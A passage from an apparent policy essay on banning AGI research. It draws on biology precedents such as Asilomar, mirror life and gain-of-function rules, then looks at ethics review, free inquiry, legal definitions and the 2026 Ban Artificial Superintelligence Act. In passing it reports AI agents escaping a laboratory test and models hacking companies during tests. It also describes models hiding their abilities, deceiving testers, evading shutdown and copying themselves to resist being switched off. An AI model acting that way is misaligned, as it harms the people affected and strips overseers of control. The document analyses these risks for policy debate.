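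A ban also needs public consent. A dying patient hasn't agreed to wait for her cure, and a ban would actively stop others from trying to help her. Most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an old one, which favours restriction, but the patient's interest still counts. The lack of consent is a good reason to take the decision away from companies, but it doesn't show what the public should decide.

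### "Someone else will build it"

Many developers accept that AGI is dangerous but work towards it anyway, arguing that others would build it if they stopped. Häggström quotes a 2019 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "technology happens because it is possible". A company may also believe that the world is safer if it builds AGI first. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI, and each new company added another competitor.

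The defence has some force against the argument from expected harm, which depends on the difference a person makes. If an engineer resigns and an equally able replacement starts the next morning, the resignation hardly changes the risk. But a company that joins a race does change the risk. Suppose a rival working alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a more careful company has a 6% chance. If the careful company joins and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 8%. If competition then leads both to cut their testing, adding three percentage points to each figure, the overall risk rises to 11%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

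Häggström replies that explaining a behaviour doesn't excuse it. He compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, but if they all do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A player who always betrays the others because they might betray him helps bring about the outcome he gives as his reason.

The defence is also a much weaker argument against a law than against a personal refusal. An engineer who resigns can't stop her replacement from doing the work, but a law that bound every developer could. If a company builds AGI only because others would, it has a reason to support such a law, provided the law also binds developers in rival countries.

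### Why not wait until deployment?

Some people accept that releasing a dangerous AGI would be wrong but see no harm in research, because there would be many chances to stop before a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument and then criticises it. It begins with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who responds to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer with "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, which is still far off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from people misusing AI.

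Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the checkpoint before its creation more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. New abilities often appear without warning, and attempts to interpret a network's inner workings can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked laboratories to pause for six months, and none did.

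Their reply is strongest for a fully formed superintelligence and weaker for the less capable systems that would probably come first, such as the agents that Hugging Face managed to shut out in July 2026. The value of the later checkpoints therefore depends on how long such systems remain the most capable, and rapid self-improvement could make that period short.

The better reason to look at research is that it can do harm before anyone deploys anything, as the July incident showed. To test a model, a company has to run it. Häggström gives the example of a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people. The company would have to be sure that the model couldn't manipulate its testers before letting them near it, but it would need the testers to find that out. The pause that Bostrom favours would fall in this period, after AGI existed but before its full release. He is probably right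 that researchers would learn most about safety then, but they would also be working with the most dangerous system anyone had built.

Research results also remain available after a company decides not to use them. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, development could restart explosively when the pause ended. A rule that restricted only deployment would let unused knowledge accumulate, and competitors could copy any published research.

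These reasons apply to some research much more than to the rest. A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning puts nobody in danger by proving it, but a team that trains a highly capable agent and gives it access to company computers might. An engineer who publishes a cheaper way to train models falls in between, and their responsibility depends on what others will foreseeably do with the method. The moral objection is strongest against training and running the most capable systems without good evidence that they are safe. It doesn't justify calling all work on general intelligence wrong, particularly work meant to find that evidence.

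### Machine suffering

Yampolskiy also argued that AGI research is unethical because experiments might make an AGI suffer. According to Klotz's summary, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a global moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it could lead to suffering on a huge scale. Programs are far easier to copy than animals are to breed, so a single design mistake might create millions of suffering minds.

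Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, take the danger seriously but reject the moratorium. Experts disagree about whether machines can be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that there was at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness requires life. Butlin and Lappas think developers might create consciousness by accident, so a ban on studying it wouldn't prevent the suffering and would leave people less able to recognise it. Developers of an AI design called Perceiver, for example, unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", a system for sharing information across the mind that some scientists associate with consciousness. If researchers knew what consciousness required, they might be able to build useful machines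 without it.

Butlin and Lappas would allow organisations to develop conscious systems only if this contributed significantly to understanding the benefits and risks of machine consciousness or preventing mistreatment, and if they took effective steps to minimise suffering. Organisations should proceed gradually, consult outside experts, avoid overconfident public claims, and share their findings without giving careless developers the means to copy a conscious system. An organisation that came to believe it had created one by accident should generally pause. These principles are voluntary, and they depend on whether a system might be conscious rather than whether it is general. The concern would therefore apply to a narrow system that could suffer but not to an AGI that felt nothing.

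## When has other research been forbidden, and on what grounds?

Yampolskiy put AGI research in the same class as work that society already restricts, so the record of those restrictions matters to his argument. Scientists and governments have rarely tried to stop a line of research because of what its results might do. Six of the best-known attempts all come from biology:

| Research | What the restriction covered | Main reason | Who decided | How anyone could tell | Did it hold? |
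|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972 treaty) | Developing, making or stockpiling them | Mass killing | Governments | No inspectors, so mainly spying and defectors | No, the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Certain experiments combining genes from different organisms | Escape of dangerous genes | Scientists | Colleagues and published papers | Yes, until safety rules replaced it |
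| Human reproductive cloning (from about 2001) | Producing a cloned baby | Harm to the child, human dignity | National legislatures | A DNA test | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Gain-of-function research (2014) | US funding for experiments that make germs more dangerous | Escape from a laboratory | The White House | Researchers' own declarations, now with audits | Partly, since private money was exempt |
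| Heritable genome editing (2015) | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Harm to the child and its descendants | Scientists, then governments | A DNA test | Mostly, with a known breach in 2018 |
| Mirror life (2024) | Creating bacteria from mirror-image molecules | An infection that nothing could stop | Scientists and funders | Papers and grant applications | Yes, so far |

### Pauses that scientists chose

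In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that genes for cancer or drug resistance would cross into new species and escape from the laboratory, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they wrote an open letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all observed the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

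About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The conference led to safety guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia recounts. The guidelines required more secure laboratories and weaker strains of bacteria for riskier experiments. Most of the work then resumed, and within a few years companies were using modified bacteria to make human insulin.

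Asilomar is therefore a precedent for a short pause followed by graded rules, but it gives little support to a permanent ban. It worked partly because biologists knew how to contain a bacterium, for example by using a strain that dies outside the laboratory. AI developers have no containment method as dependable, as OpenAI discovered in the Hugging Face incident.

Mirror life is a closer match for Yampolskiy's proposal, because the scientists involved want nobody to create it. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop it. According to Noema's *The Doomsday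 Organism*, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt and published a 299-page technical report in December 2024.

Some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria research were giving up their own work. Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun trying to develop a mirror cell around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom and call this research an exception. They would change their minds if there were compelling evidence that mirror bacteria didn't pose unacceptable risks, so they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, as Klotz would for AGI.

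Their appeal has had results. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium. ECOticias reports that two foundations have refused to fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed an international code of conduct as a step towards binding rules.

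But the pause hasn't yet faced a hard test. The scientists estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, so they have given up little by holding back for two years. Research on mirror molecules continues because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them good drugs, but this research also brings a mirror cell closer. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make one was growing, since laboratories had already built several of its parts, according to BBC Science Focus. The danger is also uncertain. British government advisers have pointed out that mirror-image molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports.

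### Cloned and edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning babies. Most cloned animal embryos die and some of the survivors are unhealthy, so trying to clone a human would probably harm the child. Many people also think copying a person is degrading, even if the copy is healthy.

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty on human cloning in 2001. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, all the members of the United Nations agreed that nobody should produce a cloned baby, but they failed to agree on a treaty. A group led by the United States also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo to obtain stem cells and never start a pregnancy. Britain had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001 but allowed therapeutic cloning, and its health secretary said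 a total ban would deny treatments to patients, the trust reported.

After three and a half years of negotiation on human cloning, the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2017) describes the negotiation as intense and emotional. The Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. According to the United Nations, several delegations voted against it because its reference to "human life" could imply a ban on all cloning.

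Countries agreed on banning the cloning of babies, but they failed to get a treaty because its supporters tried to extend it to related research that others valued. This is an awkward precedent for people who want to ban AGI but keep other AI. National laws were enough for cloning because few people wanted to produce a cloned baby and nobody gained an advantage by doing it first.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants will inherit. The organisers of a 2015 international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique in a pregnancy until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to its use. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of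 a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, reports that He served three years in prison and that the Chinese government changed the law. *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, describes a Chinese guideline that now prohibits editing embryos for reproduction.

The 2015 consensus didn't prevent the births, which became public only afterwards. A DNA test can show that someone has broken the rule, but only once the child exists. A rule against AGI research that officials could enforce only after someone had built AGI would be of little use if AGI were as dangerous as Yampolskiy fears.

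Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* reports that scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on such editing in March 2019, with support from several national academies. In 2025, three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year pause. They repeated the call that November in response to companies trying to normalise the practice, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) give three reasons for the pause: a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already avoid it by screening embryos, so a moratorium denies treatment to very few people.

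Three American startups were reported in 2025 to be considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, and Undark (2026) says that one of them shut down in March 2026. After new work on human embryos at Columbia University, Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, asked for a temporary moratorium on using such methods to produce children. The technique is improving, and if it becomes safe, one of the main reasons for restricting it will disappear.

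### Weapons and dangerous germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, a step Joy admired. The treaty had broad moral support and the weapons had almost no commercial value, yet it suffered the worst violation of the six restrictions. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

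The treaty has no inspectors, and talks on adding some collapsed in 2001. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because whether work is allowed depends largely on its purpose. A scientist may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the same equipment could be used to grow it for a bomb. The treaty still achieved something, since other countries destroyed their stockpiles and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons, but the countries that obeyed it were less well armed than they believed.

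Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, often to find out how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. After accidents at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding in October 2014 for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH resumed funding in December 2017, once the government had a review process. The government issued wider rules in 2024, but President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025, the week the rules were due to take effect. His order also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

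The United States Government (2026) published the new policy in July. It bars federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist a drug, recreating an extinct one and creating mirror organisms. An independent board must first review any project that might produce such an outcome. Researchers declare in writing whether the rules cover their work, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

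The policy replaces lists with a judgement about risk, so a project needs review if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Yampolskiy wanted his boards to make a very similar judgement about AGI. Biologists have found the policy's approach troubling. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, said the policy could prove too lenient or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Of 40 projects that the government had suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall accused the government of trying to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease.

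The American Society for Microbiology warned that the gain-of-function policy would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities instead, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria so that reviewers reach consistent decisions. Biologists can draw on decades of experience with germs when they write such criteria, but nobody has comparable experience with AGI.

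The policy also leaves privately funded laboratories free to continue, although a university that takes federal money must report such work. The government acknowledges that stopping the research everywhere would require a new law. This gap would be much larger in AI, where most funding is private.

### How AGI research compares

A cloned baby is easy to define and a DNA test can identify one, but nobody has an equivalent test for AGI. A training run intended to produce a better customer service agent might also produce a system that can do most of an AI researcher's job, and the developers may not know until they have trained it. In this respect AGI research is closer to biological weapons and gain-of-function work, where restrictions have been hardest to apply. Regulators would have one advantage, because the data centres that train frontier models are much harder to hide than a fermenter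 for growing biological agents.

Nobody was making much money from human reproductive cloning or mirror bacteria when the restrictions began. Recombinant DNA was valuable, and the pause on that research soon gave way to rules that allowed it. This suggests that AGI research would be harder to restrict than cloning, because companies have invested enormous sums in it and would lose far more than any fertility clinic lost from a cloning ban.

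Moral agreement was also easier to reach about human cloning than about AGI. People could picture a sick child, and animal experiments had shown how likely cloning was to produce one. AGI researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. Almost nobody needs a cloned baby, but a ban on AGI research might deprive some patients of a cure.

*AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint, compares AI with mirror life and attributes the success of the mirror life pause to five conditions. Researchers in the field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the research community was small, no country had staked its position on being first to develop the technology, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. AGI research meets only the last condition,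 and only in part, since Yoshua Bengio and some other founders of modern AI now warn against it.

In 2013, when Yampolskiy wrote, AGI research was more like mirror life research than it is today. The field was small, little money was at stake and most people thought success was decades away. But hardly any of the leading researchers shared his fears, so even then the field lacked the agreement about danger that mirror life researchers reached. The mirror life case suggests that a group of scientists can stop early if they recognise the danger early, but it doesn't show how to stop an existing industry.

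Six cases can't establish which conditions matter most, particularly when one of them is only two years old. Some of the bans may also look more successful than they were because few people wanted to do what they prohibited. A ban on AGI would have to change the behaviour of people who very much want to build it, and among these precedents only the weapons treaty attempted anything similar.

### Why ethics review misses AGI research

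An American university that wants to give volunteers an experimental drug must first get approval from an institutional review board. These boards developed to protect research subjects after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. If a team asks 200 volunteers to chat with a new AI model, a board can check that they have consented and that their data will stay private, but it will usually not review the model's training if that involves no volunteers.

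Even when a board reviews an AI project, it can't consider the danger that worries Yampolskiy. Under the federal Common Rule, at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The Justice Department's copy, eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, has the same wording and gives effects on public policy as an example. The limit is useful because it stops a board from blocking a study of prisons or welfare just because its members dislike what the results might lead to. But it also means a board could approve an AGI project as safe for the volunteers without considering whether it was safe for anyone else.

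Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who want a grant from the university's main AI institute must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy then comments, and the institute withholds the money until the process is complete. Of the first 41 proposals, the panel asked for further work on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported all 41 (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

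A team developing a stress sensor for workplaces, for example, knew that oppressive employers might use it to spy on staff, but offered only a general promise to respect privacy. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers replied with plans to protect their own data, but didn't address what would happen once a company sold the sensor. They eventually agreed to explain the importance of the sensor's privacy features in every paper they published, and the panel accepted this.

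In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version, gives a confidence interval of 37 to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again. Some had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they may have been more sympathetic than most. The survey asked what researchers thought of the process and did not measure whether it prevented any harm.

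By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). It found a risk of bias in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Losing control of an AI system isn't among the seven common risks it lists, which is unsurprising for projects averaging about $400,000 each. One team that had proposed a program to predict which new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the panel for more help. That is a good result, but it depended on conscientious researchers. Like any funding rule, the review also doesn't apply to companies that fund their own research.

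Scientific conferences review ethics when the research is mostly finished. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, can flag a paper as ethically questionable, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. Of these, 217 had no visible changes in response to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17%) had changes in methods or procedures.

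Some flags may have been mistaken, and the study couldn't count authors who dropped a project because of one. Still, authors often made concessions while reviewers could raise their scores, then abandoned those concessions after a rejection. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit and that conferences review a project's ethics before the experiments begin, but neither reform would affect a company that keeps its research secret.

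### The European research exemption

The EU's AI Act is a law that covers private companies, but it too exempts some research. It doesn't apply to models developed and used only for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into use. The second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators probably had planned trials in mind, such as trying out a hiring program at a real firm, and an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test doesn't clearly count as real-world testing.

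In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the European Commission began talks with both developers, according to The Financial Express. Experts disagree about whether the exemption covers such tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Even if he is right, the law would apply only once the agent had escaped. The exemption would still let a developer run a very dangerous model inside its own laboratory, which is the stage that worries people who want to restrict research.

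### Freedom of inquiry

Human rights law protects scientific research. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress, so a ban on AGI could affect patients as well as scientists. But governments may limit these rights by law to promote the general welfare. Germany punishes human cloning with up to five years in prison, even though its constitution protects freedom of research.

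The US Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments, but lower courts have repeatedly treated computer code as speech, which the amendment does protect. In the 1990s the government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to publish it abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, though the court later withdrew the opinion to hear the case again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

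That protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for copying encrypted DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A court might reason similarly about AGI. A law against publishing a paper on a new learning algorithm would be very hard to defend, but a law against running that algorithm on 100,000 chips would be easier to defend because it would restrict an activity rather than an idea. The weights of a finished model are harder to classify because they are a list of numbers that no person can read as an argument but that other researchers can study.

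Other critics worry more about how restrictions affect scientists than about what courts would allow. In *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed researchers at leading American departments and found that informal pressures, such as fear of public controversy, shaped their choices more than formal rules did. Scientists avoided some topics that no law had forbidden. If AGI research became disreputable, cautious people might similarly avoid related work that was harmless or that would make AI safer, such as research on how models deceive their testers, which requires models capable of deception.

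In *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope list practical reasons to avoid legal bans on research. Laws are imprecise and slow to change, science crosses borders, it is hard to predict what a ban will prevent, and legislators respond to pressures that have little to do with the risk. Marchant and Pope prefer codes of conduct, voluntary standards and limits on publication. The dispute over tuberculosis research supports their point about imprecision. But He Jiankui ignored a voluntary standard, and AI companies competing for huge profits have stronger reasons to ignore one than he had.

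A common reply to the objection from freedom is that society has always limited how scientists work. Researchers may study pain but not by torturing people, and they may study plague but only in a secure laboratory. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further, arguing that freedom of inquiry is one value among several, so scientists can have a duty to leave some questions alone if the answers would gravely harm people who are already badly off. He doesn't think the state should enforce that duty, because an official ban would make the forbidden conclusion look like a suppressed truth. His main example is research that looks for natural differences in ability between races or sexes, where the harm comes from what people believe afterwards. With AGI the feared harm comes from a machine, so his worry about suppressed truths has less force.

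The reply works well in biology because there is usually a clear step between a design and a living thing. The 2026 rules on dangerous germs generally permit purely computational research, even when it designs a new germ, and apply once someone proposes to make one. AI has no such step, because running the program is itself the hazardous act. A restriction could still leave people free to write about AGI, prove theorems about it and run small experiments, while limiting the training and use of the most capable systems. Researchers would lose some freedom for the same reason that virologists can't test every theory about smallpox, since some facts about large models can't be learned from small ones.

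## Can a law tell AGI research from other AI research?

A law that limited the training and use of the most capable AI systems would have to say which systems it meant. A definition that is too broad would stop work that nobody fears, and one that is too narrow would let developers carry on with the dangerous work under another name. Five imaginary projects show how hard it is to avoid both mistakes:

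- A biology group trains a network to predict the shape of a protein from the sequence of its parts.
- A software company sells a coding agent that writes programs, tests them and repairs them.
- Two graduate students devise an algorithm that trains a model to the same standard with a fifth of the usual computing power.
- A safety team does an interpretability study, which means working out what the parts of a network do. The team switches off parts of a frontier model and records how its answers change.
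- A company trains a new general model on 100,000 chips for two months.

A legislator who accepted the case for restriction would want her law to cover the large training run but not the protein predictor or the interpretability study. The coding agent and the training algorithm are harder to classify because both have many harmless uses, but an AI company could also use either to build its next frontier model sooner. She would want the law to cover them only when they are used for that purpose.

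### Five possible tests

The legislator could start with the researchers' aim and restrict any project intended to produce AGI. Laws often depend on purpose, as the treaty on biological weapons does, and prosecutors can infer a purpose from plans and emails. This test would rightly leave the predictor and the interpretability study alone. But it would also exempt the software company, which only wants to sell a programming tool, and the students, who want a cheaper method, and the company with 100,000 chips can say that it wants a better chatbot. She could judge the aim of the whole organisation instead. But Google DeepMind, whose founders set out to build AGI, also made AlphaFold, the best-known protein-structure predictor. Her law would forbid AlphaFold at DeepMind and allow an identical program at a university.

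A capability test would measure what a system can do, regardless of intentions. For example, the law might restrict any model that outscored the median adult on eight of ten mental faculties. The protein predictor is superhuman at one task and useless at the rest, so the law would not restrict it. A coding agent built on a strong general model would probably be over the limit, but its score would depend partly on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra's puzzle results showed.

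Capability tests can't be used on the large training run until it is under way, because developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have partly trained it. They could then test it every few days and stop at the limit, though the model might hide its abilities. The students' algorithm has no abilities to measure. And if the law banned possession of highly capable models, the safety team couldn't study them.

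Computing power is easier to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed. Over two months they would do about 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times a limit of 10^25, so the law would apply before the run started. A small protein predictor would fall far below the limit, but a very large protein or weather model would exceed it even though neither is AGI research. The software company might stay under the limit by adding tools to a model that someone else had trained.

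The students' algorithm would escape a limit on computing power and also weaken it. A model that used to need 4 × 10^25 operations would be just as capable with 8 × 10^24, which is below the limit.

A law could instead restrict the use of AI to do AI research. This test follows most directly from worries about self-improvement. It would cover the coding agent when an AI company used it to design training runs, but not when a bank used it to repair a website. The algorithm would be lawful if the students found it by hand but restricted if an agent found it, even though it would be equally useful to a careless developer either way. The test would also cover the interpretability study if agents ran the experiments. Since engineers at the leading companies now use AI for most of their programming, the law would also have to specify how much AI help is allowed.

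Finally, a law could define the forbidden research by the outcome people fear, such as a permanent loss of human control. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that regulation has to act before the harm, since nobody can prosecute a developer after an extinction. Legislators could instead ban systems that *could* cause the outcome, but the law would then depend on a capability that nobody can safely try out. Before a large training run, usually nobody would know whether the resulting system would have that capability.

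| Project | Aim | Capability | Computing power | Activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone if small | Leaves alone | Probably leaves alone |
| Coding agent | Misses | Covers if the model is strong | Misses if the model already exists | Covers when it does AI research | Unclear |
| Training algorithm | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses if people found it | Misses |
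| Interpretability study | Leaves alone | Wrongly catches if possessing the model is a crime | Leaves alone | Wrongly catches if agents do the work | Leaves alone |
| Large training run | Covers only if the company admits to seeking AGI | Covers, but late | Covers | Covers if AI does enough of the work | Unclear until afterwards |

None of the tests deals well with training algorithms. A short paper can describe one, and it does no harm until someone uses it to train a dangerous model. Legislators would probably do better to regulate training runs, particularly in the United States, where courts are reluctant to restrict publication.

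The lawyer's essay recommends clear thresholds for concrete precursors, which it says is how nuclear treaties succeeded. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, but it is less reliable. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics, whereas the computing power needed for a given ability falls whenever someone finds a better algorithm. Computing power may therefore work better for deciding which models officials should examine than for deciding which ones to ban.

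### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combined several of these tests in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with certain warning signs, and pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

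The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September the definition was an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

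Suppose a regulator divided human thinking into ten domains. A system that exactly matched people in all ten would be superintelligent under the first definition but not the second. Most researchers would call such a system an AGI, so the summary in effect proposed to ban AGI. The second definition is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, but it still covers a system that beats people in six domains and fails badly in four. The result also depends on how the regulator lists the domains. If the list treated algebra, geometry and each programming language separately, a model that excelled only at mathematics and programming could "exceed" humans in most domains.

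Neither version says which humans to use for comparison. A model might be better than the median adult at law, medicine and accounting but worse than a competent lawyer, doctor or accountant. The later wording also omits any clause covering systems that someone could easily modify, so a company might remove an agent's tools, have it tested and then put them back.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Read literally, this would exclude a system that surpassed people at all but one cognitive task.

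#### The pause

The House bill's pause applies to advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, and the head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. After that, companies would submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

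Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A small protein predictor would indeed be well below the threshold. The word "modify" is a bigger problem because it could restrict safety work. The safety team in the example switches off parts of a frontier model to see what they do, which may count as modifying it. A company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a released model might also be unable to train the flaw away during the pause. An exemption for safety work would solve both problems, but it would give companies a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

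The yearly adjustment is a sensible response to better algorithms, but it may be too slow. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year for the same ability, the department would have to lower its limit from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 after 12 months to keep up. In the month before the adjustment, a developer could stay under the limit while training a model whose ability would have required nearly three times the limit when it was set.

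#### The six precursors

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system needs only one to be banned. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call describes three others as the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong outlet HK01's report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It also mentions recursive self-improvement, which overlaps with the first trait and with self-modification.

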